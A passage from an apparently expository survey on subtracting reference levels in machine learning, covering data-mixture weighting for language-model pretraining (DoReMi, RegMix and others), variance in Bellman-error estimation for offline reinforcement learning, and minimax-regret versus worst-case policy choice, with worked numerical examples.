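| Largest raw loss | 0.2 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Largest excess loss | 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Minimizing the largest raw loss still favors news, only because news has more possible sentences.

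### A baseline for each topic

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, subtracted a baseline to correct for this. They wanted one model that would work well whatever topics its users wrote about. Ordinary training failed at this. A model trained only on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, but the figure rose to 43 when reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.)

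The method sorts the training sentences into ten topics with a clustering program. For each topic, it then fits a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it, and uses that model's loss as the reference level. During training, it ranks the topics by their average excess loss so far and trains mainly on the highest-ranked ones, up to a chosen share of the text. This guards against high excess loss on any mixture of topics that makes up at least that share of the corpus.

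The simple models predict much worse than a neural network, so the reference levels are too high. As with the hospitals, this does no harm if they are too high by the same amount for every topic.

In the 2019 experiments, the method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the 10% mixture. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website, which were not in the training text. Without the baseline, the model concentrated almost entirely on news and lost much of its advantage on reviews. Without the topics, any set of sentences could count as the worst case, and perplexity rose above 80 because the worst sentences were often garbled. All the improvements were on reviews, which are more predictable than news, and ordinary training did better on common news sentences.

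### DoReMi step by step

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to choose the training data for a much larger model. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model of the same size, the proxy, from scratch. At each training step, raise the weights of the sources where its loss exceeds the reference model's, and train it on the weighted loss.
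3. Average each source's weight over all the steps, and discard the proxy.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way, using the average weights as the sources' shares of the training text.

In the second step, the excess for source $i$ is an average over the $N_i$ tokens (words or pieces of words) from that source in the current batch:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \max\big\{\ell_{\text{proxy},j} - \ell_{\text{ref},j},\; 0\big\}$$

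The method then multiplies the source's weight by $e^{\lambda_i}$ and rescales the weights, as in the game between weights and models. It also mixes in a small equal share for every source so that no weight reaches zero.

The next table shows one update for three invented sources with equal starting weights, ignoring the tiny equal share. In this example, the proxy's loss is at least as high as the reference model's on every token. The last column shows what the weights would be if the update used the proxy's raw loss.

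| Source | Proxy loss | Reference loss | Excess | New weight | New weight from raw loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Forum | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Code | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The forum has the highest loss but the least room for improvement, at least by the reference model's standard.

Xie and colleagues replace negative differences with zero, which they call clipping, because the update rule requires non-negative losses. But clipping each token separately can make the excess too large. Suppose the proxy's loss on the forum is 0.5 higher than the other model's on half the tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest. The true excess is zero, but the clipped excess is 0.25. The forum would then gain more weight than a source where the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher on every token.

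### Why a noisy source can need less text

Xie and colleagues also simulated three sources that use a vocabulary of three words. The first source always produces the same word, the second produces the words with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces all three equally often. The model estimates each source's probabilities separately, starting from the guess that all words are equally likely. After $n$ words from a source, its expected squared error is

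$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2}$$

where $H$ measures how noisy the source is and $\Delta$ is the squared error of the starting guess. DoReMi gave the sources weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. For 500 words in total, the formula gives these errors:

| Source | Error with equal shares | Error with DoReMi's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same word | 0.000024 | 0.000017 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0015 |
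| All words equally likely | 0.0039 | 0 |

All three errors fall even though the noisiest source gets no text, but only because the starting guess is exactly right for that source. When the starting guess is not exactly right, the error after many words is roughly $H/n$, so a noisier source needs more text to reach the same accuracy. A high noise floor alone is therefore not a reason to give a source less text.

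### Results from 2023

The main experiment used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The reference and proxy models each had 280 million parameters, and the final model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation used to train the large one.

DoReMi raised the share of general web pages in the training data from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers on arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. The model trained on the new mix matched the original model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It also had lower loss than the original model on all 22 sources, including those whose share had shrunk.

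To test whether subtracting the reference loss mattered, Xie and colleagues also chose weights using only one of the two losses. They then trained 280-million-parameter models on the resulting mixtures.

| How the weights were chosen | Average loss over the 22 sources | Highest loss on any source |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | 2.39 |
| Excess loss | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| Proxy's raw loss | 2.62 | 2.66 |
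| Preference for low reference loss | 4.18 | 4.27 |

Choosing the mixture by raw loss was meant to reduce the worst-case raw loss, but it gave a higher one than the default mixture. This is good evidence for subtracting a reference level when choosing a mixture. It is less clear that differences in noise explain the result, because the losses reported for the 8-billion-parameter baseline range only from 1.58 to 1.71 across the 22 sources, which is surprisingly narrow for text as varied as computer code and film subtitles.

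### What the weights depend on

If the reference model has learned a source badly, its baseline loss there is too high, and the source gets too little weight. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, each time training a new reference model on the latest weights. On a second collection, which had eight sources, the share of conversations rose from 10% after the first round to 22% after the second, while forums fell from 16% to 4%. A third round changed almost nothing. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the first round's weights was about as accurate as one trained with equal weights. With the second round's weights, it did about as well as with weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

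Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) argue in *DoGE* that this objective makes the proxy imitate the reference model instead of reducing the average loss. They ran DoReMi on seven sources for 10,000 and for 50,000 steps, and the resulting weights differed by 0.08 on average, more than half the average weight of 0.14. Compared with equal weights, the weights from the shorter run slightly lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, while those from the longer run raised it on most tasks.

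The size of the small models also matters. With small models of 280 million parameters, DoReMi gave general web pages a weight of 0.61, but with 1 billion parameters the weight was 0.12 and the largest share went to another web collection, OpenWebText2. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 26.6% with the first set of weights and 22.4% with the second, compared with a baseline of 20.0%.

Xie and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter proxy did no better than an ordinary model of that size on any of the 22 sources, and they suspect that the training method works less well for larger proxies. The proxy is the model trained directly on the worst-case excess criterion, so DoReMi's success shows that the criterion can be used to find useful mixtures, but not that training on it produces good models.

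The weights also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the proxy's total excess on a page of code is 100, the excess per token is 0.2 with a tokenizer that divides the page into 500 tokens and 0.1 with one that divides it into 1,000. Switching tokenizers can change the scale of the excess more for one source than for another, as if only one hospital had changed the scale of its severity score.

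### Fitting a curve to many small runs

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared several weighting methods on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. DoReMi had lower average perplexity than equal shares on three combinations, but its perplexity was 5.3 points higher on one and 6.9 points higher on another. A method that trains models on several mixtures and fits a curve to their losses beat equal shares on four combinations, and at worst its perplexity was 1.6 points higher. It used up to ten extra training runs, while DoReMi used two. DoReMi's results were uneven partly because its update treats each source separately, even though training on one source can reduce the loss on another.

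RegMix is the best-known curve-fitting method. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts loss from each source's share, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The method assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same for larger models and more text. In their tests, RegMix matched or exceeded DoReMi with 10% of the computation.

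Two papers compare the methods on the Pile, using final models with 1 billion parameters. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends RegMix so that the mixture changes during training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces ByDoRe, which learns a probability distribution over the weights from a validation loss. The table gives average scores over 13 tasks. The tasks and test conditions differ between the papers, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

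| Test | Hand-chosen mixture | DoReMi | RegMix | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 25 billion tokens | 44.80 | 47.10 | 47.41 | 48.44 |
| Yuan and colleagues, all sources | 45.75 | 47.94 | 48.22 | 48.50 |
| Yuan and colleagues, code and emails only | 37.72 | 38.18 | 33.15 | 38.35 |

With all the sources available, RegMix beat DoReMi by only about 0.3 points in each paper. With only computer code and emails from the company Enron, it scored five points lower than DoReMi. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the ranking of mixtures changing as the amount of text grew, which violated RegMix's assumption. The amounts of computation are harder to compare. Yuan and colleagues calculate that RegMix needed about 1.5 times as much as DoReMi, rather than a tenth as much, presumably because they assumed a much smaller DoReMi proxy.

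They also tested a model trained only on the Pile's general web pages. It scored 47.83, almost as high as DoReMi's 47.94, so most of the improvement over the hand-chosen mixture may come from using more web text. Liu and colleagues also found that good task performance correlated more strongly with low loss on web text than with low loss on sources such as Wikipedia. A small excess on every source may therefore not prepare a model best for these tasks. Task scores also do not show which method has the smallest worst-case excess.

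Curve fitting has also reached large-scale training. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that the Allen Institute for AI used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They recommend at least $3(m+1)$ small runs for $m$ sources, or 75 runs for 24 sources. For each task $i$, they fit the formula

$$\text{loss}_i(p) = c_i + \exp\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j\Big)$$

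where $p_j$ is the share of source $j$, and $c_i$ and $A_{ij}$ are fitted numbers. They then minimize the average predicted loss over all tasks, with a penalty for moving far from the sources' natural shares and a limit on repeated text. The constant $c_i$ resembles a reference level, because no mixture can bring the predicted loss below it. But it has no effect on the chosen mixture, because the method minimizes an average. Developers who care about average task performance therefore avoid the problem of estimating reference levels.

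Excess-loss weighting is still used, mostly for comparison. *GEM* (2026) and *CausalMix* (2026) include DoReMi among their baselines, and *DataFlex* (2026) provides a new implementation that works with current open models. Newer methods often need no reference model. For example, *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) divides each source's weight by the square root of its recent loss. A source with a loss of 4 then gets half the weight of a source with a loss of 1, whereas group DRO would favor the source with the higher loss.

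## Noise in the errors of value functions learned from fixed data

The noise floor is the same for every model on any one source of text or group of patients, but not in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without trying new actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials and online education among the possible uses of this approach, because bad experiments can harm real patients or students and accurate simulators of people are hard to build. Many of these methods learn to predict long-run reward, and the noise in that task depends on the candidate prediction itself.

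### Value functions and the Bellman error

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, for example which treatment to give a patient in a certain condition. Its value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

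The obvious estimate is the average total reward in the recorded runs, but those runs usually come from a different policy. If the old policy chose at random between two actions and the new one always makes a definite choice, only about one 20-step run in a million follows the new policy throughout. Researchers therefore often learn from single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. They rely on an equation that the true value function satisfies everywhere:

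$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi)\big]$$

Here $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the value of the next state if the policy chooses the action there. A candidate value function $f$ may violate the equation, and the size of the violation is its Bellman error:

$$f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma f(s',\pi)\big]$$

Only the true value function has a Bellman error of zero in every state and for every action.

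### Why the raw loss selects the wrong values

A recorded transition contains only one of the possible next states, so the expectation in the Bellman error is unknown. The simplest substitute is to compare $f(s,a)$ with the target from that one transition, $y_f = r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$, and average the squared differences. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) applies this fact to the difference between $f(s,a)$ and the target, which gives

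$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a) - y_f)^2\big] = (\text{Bellman error})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y_f \mid s,a)$$

Squared loss in ordinary regression splits in the same way, but Jiang and Xie point out that the noise there does not depend on the model. Here, the target $y_f$ contains the candidate's own estimate for the next state, so the target's variance differs between candidates. Chen and Jiang (2019) observe in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that the raw loss penalizes candidates whose estimates vary a lot between possible next states, even when the true values vary just as much.

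Suppose a patient in a start state moves with equal probability to a good state or a bad state. The start state yields no reward, the good state yields +1 and the bad state yields −1. The process ends after the good or bad state. There is only one action and no discounting, so the true values are 0, +1 and −1. A candidate value function assigns 0 to the start state, $c$ to the good state and $-c$ to the bad state, so it is correct if $c = 1$. Half the recorded transitions begin in the start state and a quarter begin in each of the others.

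At the start state the candidate predicts 0 and the target is $c$ or $-c$, so the squared difference is always $c^2$. At each of the other two states it is $(1-c)^2$. The raw loss is

$$0.5c^2 + 0.5(1-c)^2$$

| $c$ | Raw loss | Variance | Squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 (true values) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The raw loss is lowest at $c = 0.5$, and it is no lower for the true value function than for a candidate that assigns 0 to every state. Choosing $c = 0.5$ could affect treatment. Moving a patient from the bad state to the good one is worth 2, but with $c = 0.5$ it seems to be worth only 1, so a treatment that does this at a cost of 1.5 would seem not worth using.

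More data of the same kind would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited sample. Changing the loss does not help either. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) examined losses based on absolute differences and found the same problem, which arises because the candidate value function appears in its own target.

### Two next states from the same starting point

One solution is to observe two independent next states after the same state and action. This gives two targets, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the average of $(f - y_1)(f - y_2)$ is the squared Bellman error, with no variance term. In the example, the two targets at the start state have the same sign half the time, so the product is $c^2$ or $-c^2$ with equal probability and averages zero. Jiang and Xie trace this idea, called double sampling, to Baird (1995). Double sampling resembles estimating a noise floor from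 repeated labels.

*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses double samples to bound how far the fitted function's squared Bellman error can exceed the lowest in its class. The bound holds even when no function in the class is close to the true value function. The paper describes the need for double samples as a major limitation.

Hospital records don't contain a second sample of what could follow the same treatment, since nobody can return a patient to an earlier condition and see what else might have happened. The estimator in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) has the same product form and requires a system that can reset to an earlier point. The problem disappears when each action has only one possible outcome, because a second sample is then redundant, as *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning*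 (2021) notes.

### Subtracting the best fit to the same targets

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, found a way to remove the variance using one next state per record. They considered pairing records from similar states instead, but that would require a definition of similarity. Their method adds a second function $h$, which tries to predict the candidate's targets as well as possible. Leaving out a weight that corrects for how often the records contain each action, it solves

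$$\min_{f} \; \max_{h} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_{f,i}\big)^2 - \big(h(s_i,a_i) - y_{f,i}\big)^2\Big]$$

Both squares contain the same targets, so the variance of the targets adds the same amount to each in expectation and cancels when the second is subtracted from the first. The maximum over $h$ makes the second square as small as possible. If $h$ can match the average target for every state and action, the second square contains only noise, and subtracting it leaves the squared Bellman error of $f$.

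In the example, the best $h$ predicts 0 at the start state, where the target is $c$ or $-c$, and exactly predicts +1 and −1 at the other two states. Its loss is $0.5c^2$. Subtracting this from the raw loss leaves $0.5(1-c)^2$, which is lowest at the correct value, $c = 1$.

Antos and colleagues proved that the difference is an unbiased estimate for any fixed $f$ and $h$. Choosing the best $h$ on the same sample reintroduces some bias, as does estimating a noise floor from the same patients used to fit a model. With nine records from the start state, the best $h$ predicts the average of nine targets there, and an expected penalty of $c^2/9$ remains. If the weights stay the same, the expected objective is then lowest at $c = 0.9$.

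When all the functions are linear in a set of features, the problem has an exact solution. Antos and colleagues showed that this solution is the same as that of an older method, least-squares temporal difference learning, which finds a candidate whose differences from its targets are uncorrelated with every feature.

Another common approach, fitted Q-evaluation, keeps the targets fixed during each round. It calculates them from the previous round's function, fits a new function to them by ordinary regression, and repeats. Within a round, every candidate has the same targets and therefore the same noise, so the noise doesn't need to be subtracted to compare them. In the example, starting from $c = 0$ gives $c = 1$ after one round. But Jiang and Xie cite a result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the estimates can grow without limit in other problems, even with infinite data and a linear class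 that contains the true value function.

### How far the comparison with excess risk goes

Agarwal and Zhang compare their criterion to this method, describing the removal of the variance as "akin to considering regret instead of risk" and noting that the two approaches lead to similar minimax problems. The comparison fits because, for each candidate, the lowest possible loss of $h$ is the noise floor of a regression problem, and subtracting it from the candidate's loss gives the candidate's excess risk in that problem.

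But here the noise floor varies between candidate value functions, which are all evaluated on the same records, whereas in the earlier examples it varied between hospitals. Subtracting the floor therefore matters even though the objective is an average with fixed weights, while with the hospitals it made no difference to such an average. Antos and colleagues also use the maximum to calculate the noise floor, not to guard against a worst case.

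The argument for comparing hospitals by excess risk also requires that no candidate can lower the reference level. A value function can lower it, for example by giving every state the same value, which removes all the variance due to the next state. Even people who prefer raw risk for comparing hospitals have good reason to subtract the variance here, because the raw loss is a biased estimate of the squared Bellman error they want to minimize.

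### Guarantees and the set of plausible value functions

Antos and colleagues used their loss in a larger algorithm that repeatedly evaluates a policy and then switches to the actions with the highest estimated values. For a single recorded run of length $N$, they proved that the final policy's error falls at a rate of $1/N^{1/4}$, down to a limit that depends on the available functions. Chen and Jiang analyzed a simpler setting, with independent records and finite classes of functions, and obtained a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a version that looks for the best policy directly. At this rate, a hundred times as much data reduces the error bound by a factor of 10, compared with about 3 at the slower rate.

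If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of candidates and $\mathcal{G}$ the class of functions available as $h$, the number of records sufficient in Chen and Jiang's bound is of the order of

$$\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of return, as a share of the highest possible return, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. $C$ measures how well the records cover the situations that any policy could reach. If a policy would visit a situation ten times as often as it appears in the records, $C$ is at least 10. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

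*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses the same subtraction to keep a set of candidates instead of a single one. For each policy, it keeps every value function whose estimated squared Bellman error is below a threshold, then judges the policy by the lowest return that any of them predicts, a form of pessimism. In the example, a threshold of 0.02 with unlimited data keeps all values of $c$ from 0.8 to 1.2. Without the subtraction, keeping every candidate whose raw loss is within 0.02 of the lowest would leave values from about 0.36 to 0.64, which excludes the true value. Subtracting the same number from every candidate's loss cannot correct this, because the candidates have different variances.

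*OPRIDE* (2026) builds on their algorithm to learn from people's preferences between recorded behaviors.

### When the second function cannot fit the targets

All these results require completeness, meaning that the class $\mathcal{G}$ contains, at least approximately, the average targets of every candidate. If this condition fails, the subtracted loss is higher than the noise floor, so the candidate's Bellman error looks smaller than it is. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) concludes that the resulting error term seems unavoidable for this method.

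The difficulty arises even when choosing between two value functions. Suppose a team has the correct one for the example, with values of 0, +1 and −1, and a wrong one that is too high by 1 everywhere, with values of 1, 2 and 0, and can use only these two as $h$. The wrong candidate's targets are 2 or 0 at the start state, +1 at the good state and −1 at the bad one. Both functions predict these targets with an average squared error of 1. The subtraction therefore gives the wrong candidate a score of zero, the same as the correct one, although its squared Bellman error is 0.5. If the team adds a function with values of 1, 1 and −1, which fits the average targets exactly, the wrong candidate's score rises to 0.5.

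This example also shows why enlarging a class can do harm. A class that contains only the correct value function is complete, but adding the second candidate makes it incomplete until the team also adds the third function. In ordinary regression, by contrast, a larger class always fits the truth at least as well.

Selection problems of this kind are common in practice, because people train value functions with different settings and must choose one. Jiang and Xie describe a method called BVFT that constructs the missing functions from the two candidates:

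1. Round both candidates' predictions to a grid.
2. Put states and actions into the same group if the first candidate's rounded predictions agree and the second's do too.
3. Allow $h$ to be any function that is constant within each group.

In the example, all three states are in separate groups, so $h$ can fit every average target. With values between 0 and 10 and a grid of 0.1, there are at most about 10,000 groups, regardless of how many states the problem has. For more than two candidates, the method compares them in pairs. However, the records must cover the behavior of a simplified process that treats each group as one state, and this condition is complicated to check.

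Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good coverage and a class containing the true value function are not enough on their own. According to Jiang and Xie, Foster and colleagues confirmed this in 2021 by proving that no method can reliably estimate a policy's return from a reasonable amount of data under these two conditions alone. However, Chen and Jiang proved that if a learner has a list of possible models of the environment that includes the true one, it can calculate all the necessary targets from the list, so completeness holds without a separate assumption.

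### Recent methods and what the Bellman error misses

The minimax problem can be hard to solve with neural networks. Jiang and Xie report some successes but say the method is difficult to tune, and that a practical version of pessimism went back to iterative updates, which lack the theoretical guarantees. The variance also remains an obstacle in newer settings. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) again introduces a second function, for problems where a smooth formula replaces the maximum over next actions.

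Instead of squaring the difference between target and prediction, *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) multiplies it by a "critic" function of the state and action. It then looks for a candidate for which the average product is zero for every critic. Without the square, noise in the next state averages out. In the three-state example, the differences at the start state average zero for any critic. A critic that is +1 at the good state and −1 at the bad one gives an average of $0.5(1-c)$, which is zero only if $c = 1$. Hastings and colleagues' moment method for regression uses the same principle.

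Removing the noise leaves the Bellman error, which can be a poor measure of the error in the values. If a process never ends and $\gamma = 0.99$, a value function that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01 (0.0001 when squared), because its targets are also too high, by 0.99.

Another approach is to check a finished value function against the records without retraining it. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups states that share a prediction and compares that prediction with their average target. Averaging before squaring removes most of the noise if many records share a prediction. The check can reveal systematic errors, but *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) warns that a value function can pass it and still be wrong. In the example, a candidate that assigns 0 to all three states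 passes because their average target is also 0, but its values for the good and bad states are wrong.

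## Choosing a policy from fixed data: regret or worst-case return

A value function with a small Bellman error fits the recorded transitions, but choosing a policy also requires judging actions that the records rarely or never contain. The records are therefore consistent with several environments, each of which specifies the rewards and next states that follow every action in every state. For example, two environments can match the same medical records but differ in the effect of a treatment that no doctor tried.

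The worst case has a different meaning here because someone learning from fixed data faces only one environment, without knowing which of the candidates it is, whereas a hospital group that uses one model everywhere faces every distribution on its list. The learner's problem is Savage's original one, with environments as the states of the world.

### Three aims

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments that fit the records, and $J_M(\pi)$ the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) defines three aims for when volunteers in a medical trial may differ from future patients in unrecorded ways. The definitions work for any set of environments.

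The most cautious aim is the highest worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; J_M(\pi)$$

Someone who already has a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as current practice, can maximize the worst-case gain over it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_0)\big]$$

It is also possible to minimize the worst-case regret, which measures each policy against the best one for the same environment:

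$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_M(\pi') - J_M(\pi)\Big]$$

The best return in each environment is the reference level, so regret is excess risk with returns in place of losses.

Lei and colleagues repeat Savage's complaint that worst-case return is too pessimistic. If every policy does badly in one environment, the choice depends only on returns in that environment. Suppose treatment A helps 40% of patients in a mild winter and 10% in a severe one, while treatment B helps 90% and 5%. Worst-case return selects A, although A helps only five percentage points more patients than B in a severe winter and 50 points fewer in a mild one. The largest regret is 50 points for A and five for B, so minimizing the largest regret selects B.

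### One known action and one untried action

Suppose action A has an average reward of 0.4 in the data. Nobody has tried action B, whose reward $\theta$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A policy plays B with probability $q$ and A otherwise, so its return is $0.4(1-q) + \theta q$.

A policy that plays B with probability $q$ has its lowest return, $0.4(1-q)$, when B returns 0, so maximizing worst-case return means always playing A. At the two extremes, the policy's regret is $0.6(1-q)$ if B returns 1 and $0.4q$ if B returns 0. If the policy must commit to one action, the largest regret is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so minimizing it means choosing B. If mixing is allowed, the largest regret is smallest where the two expressions are equal, at $q = 0.6$.

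| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case gain over A | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B with probability 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always B | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

With A as the baseline, the worst-case gain is highest for A itself. The same is true of any other baseline in this example, because any change from the baseline could lower the return. Playing B more often lowers it if B's reward is 0, and playing B less often lowers it if B's reward is 1.

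Worst-case return depends on how bad B could be, and regret also depends on how good it could be. If an expert could rule out a return above 0.7 from B, the largest regret of always playing A would fall to 0.3. A would then be the single action with the lowest worst-case regret, and the best mixture would play B only 43% of the time. A would still have the best worst-case return. People who use regret therefore need a credible upper limit on what untried actions could achieve, which may be as hard to find as a lower limit.

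### Treatments for a population

A planner who treats many people can mix by giving each treatment to a share of them. The economist Charles Manski has studied this kind of choice since about 2000. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers two treatments whose average results lie between $L_A$ and $U_A$ and between $L_B$ and $U_B$, where either could be the better one. Minimizing the largest regret gives treatment B to the share

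$$\frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}$$

For the two actions above, this is $0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6$. Manski compares the split to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Giving everyone the same action risks a large loss if the other is better, while splitting guarantees some loss but limits its size.

In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski applies minimax regret to records of young offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of those confined committed no new offense within two years. Of the 89% not confined, 41% committed none. Suppose the state must confine either all offenders or none, and nothing is known about how each offender would have behaved under the other sentence.

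| Policy | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Confine no one | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Worst-case return selects no confinement, as does a direct comparison of the observed success rates, 41% without confinement and 23% with it. Minimax regret selects confinement, mainly because judges confined so few offenders that confinement could have worked very well for the rest. But this choice reverses if we assume that each sentence's success rate among offenders who did not receive it is within 50 percentage points of its rate among those who did. The largest regret is then about 0.44 for confining everyone and 0.31 for confining no one.

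Confining 55% of the offenders would reduce the largest regret to 0.25 under the original assumptions, but laws or norms of equal treatment may forbid dividing them this way. When everyone must get the same treatment, more data can even raise the largest regret. Manski computed the largest regret over all possible outcome patterns for a rule that estimates the ideal shares from a sample and then gives everyone the treatment with the larger share. It rose from about 0.34 with a sample of 25 people to 0.40 with 100. A smaller sample makes the rule's choice more random, which works somewhat like dividing people between treatments.

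Mixing is only necessary when the data leave enough doubt about which treatment is better. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) finds the threshold for a simple case. A planner sees an estimate $Y$ with standard error $\sigma$, and the true effect in the target population may differ by up to $k$ from the effect that the study estimates. If $k$ is at most about $1.25\sigma$, treating everyone when $Y$ is positive minimizes the largest regret. Above that threshold, many rules tie for the smallest value, and the paper finds that essentially all of them involve randomizing. One gives treatment with probability

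$$\Phi\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt{2k^2/\pi - \sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, $k = 2$ and an estimate of 1, the planner treats 79% of people. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a way to break the ties, which is to use the rule that randomizes for the smallest set of possible data.

### Pessimism and its guarantee

Most theory of offline reinforcement learning recommends pessimism, which means giving each policy a deliberately low estimate of its return and choosing the policy with the highest one. The usual reason is the optimizer's curse, described in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025). Even if each policy's estimate is correct on average, the highest of many estimates is usually too high, because the policy with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated by chance.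 For example, if 100 policies all have a true return of 0.5 and independent estimates with a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimate averages about 0.75. Low estimates counteract this, but there is no reason to make them lower than necessary. Li, Kuhn and Sutter construct the highest estimate that keeps the probability of overestimation below a chosen limit when there is enough data.

A low estimate also limits regret. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, give a short proof. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ an estimate that is never too high. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate. Adding and subtracting the two estimates gives

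$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is at most zero because no estimate is too high. This leaves

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)$$

The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the method underestimates the best policy. Underestimates of other policies do not affect this bound. In the example with A and B, the low estimates are 0.4 and 0. If B's true return is 0.3, A is the best policy and its estimate is exact, so the bound is zero even though nobody has tried B. If B's true return is 1, the bound is 1 and the actual regret is 0.6.

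The guarantee is strong only if the records cover the best policy well. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, list the coverage conditions that theorists use, from strongest to weakest. The strongest requires the records to include every action in every state that any policy could reach. A weaker condition limits how much more often any policy would visit a situation than that situation appears in the records. The weakest, arguably the minimum requirement, is that the records cover the situations that one optimal policy visits. Pessimism can work under this condition, but nobody can check it directly without knowing an optimal policy.

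How a method constructs its low estimate also matters. Li, Ma and Srebro studied problems where the reward is a linear function of $d$ features. One approach considers all coefficients within a ball around the fitted ones, after rescaling, and another considers all those within a box. Bellman-consistent pessimism, which keeps every value function with a small enough estimated Bellman error, corresponds to the ball in this setting. If there are 100 features and the best policy depends on only one of the rescaled coordinates, their regret bound for the box is a tenth of that for the ball.

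### The dispute over pessimism

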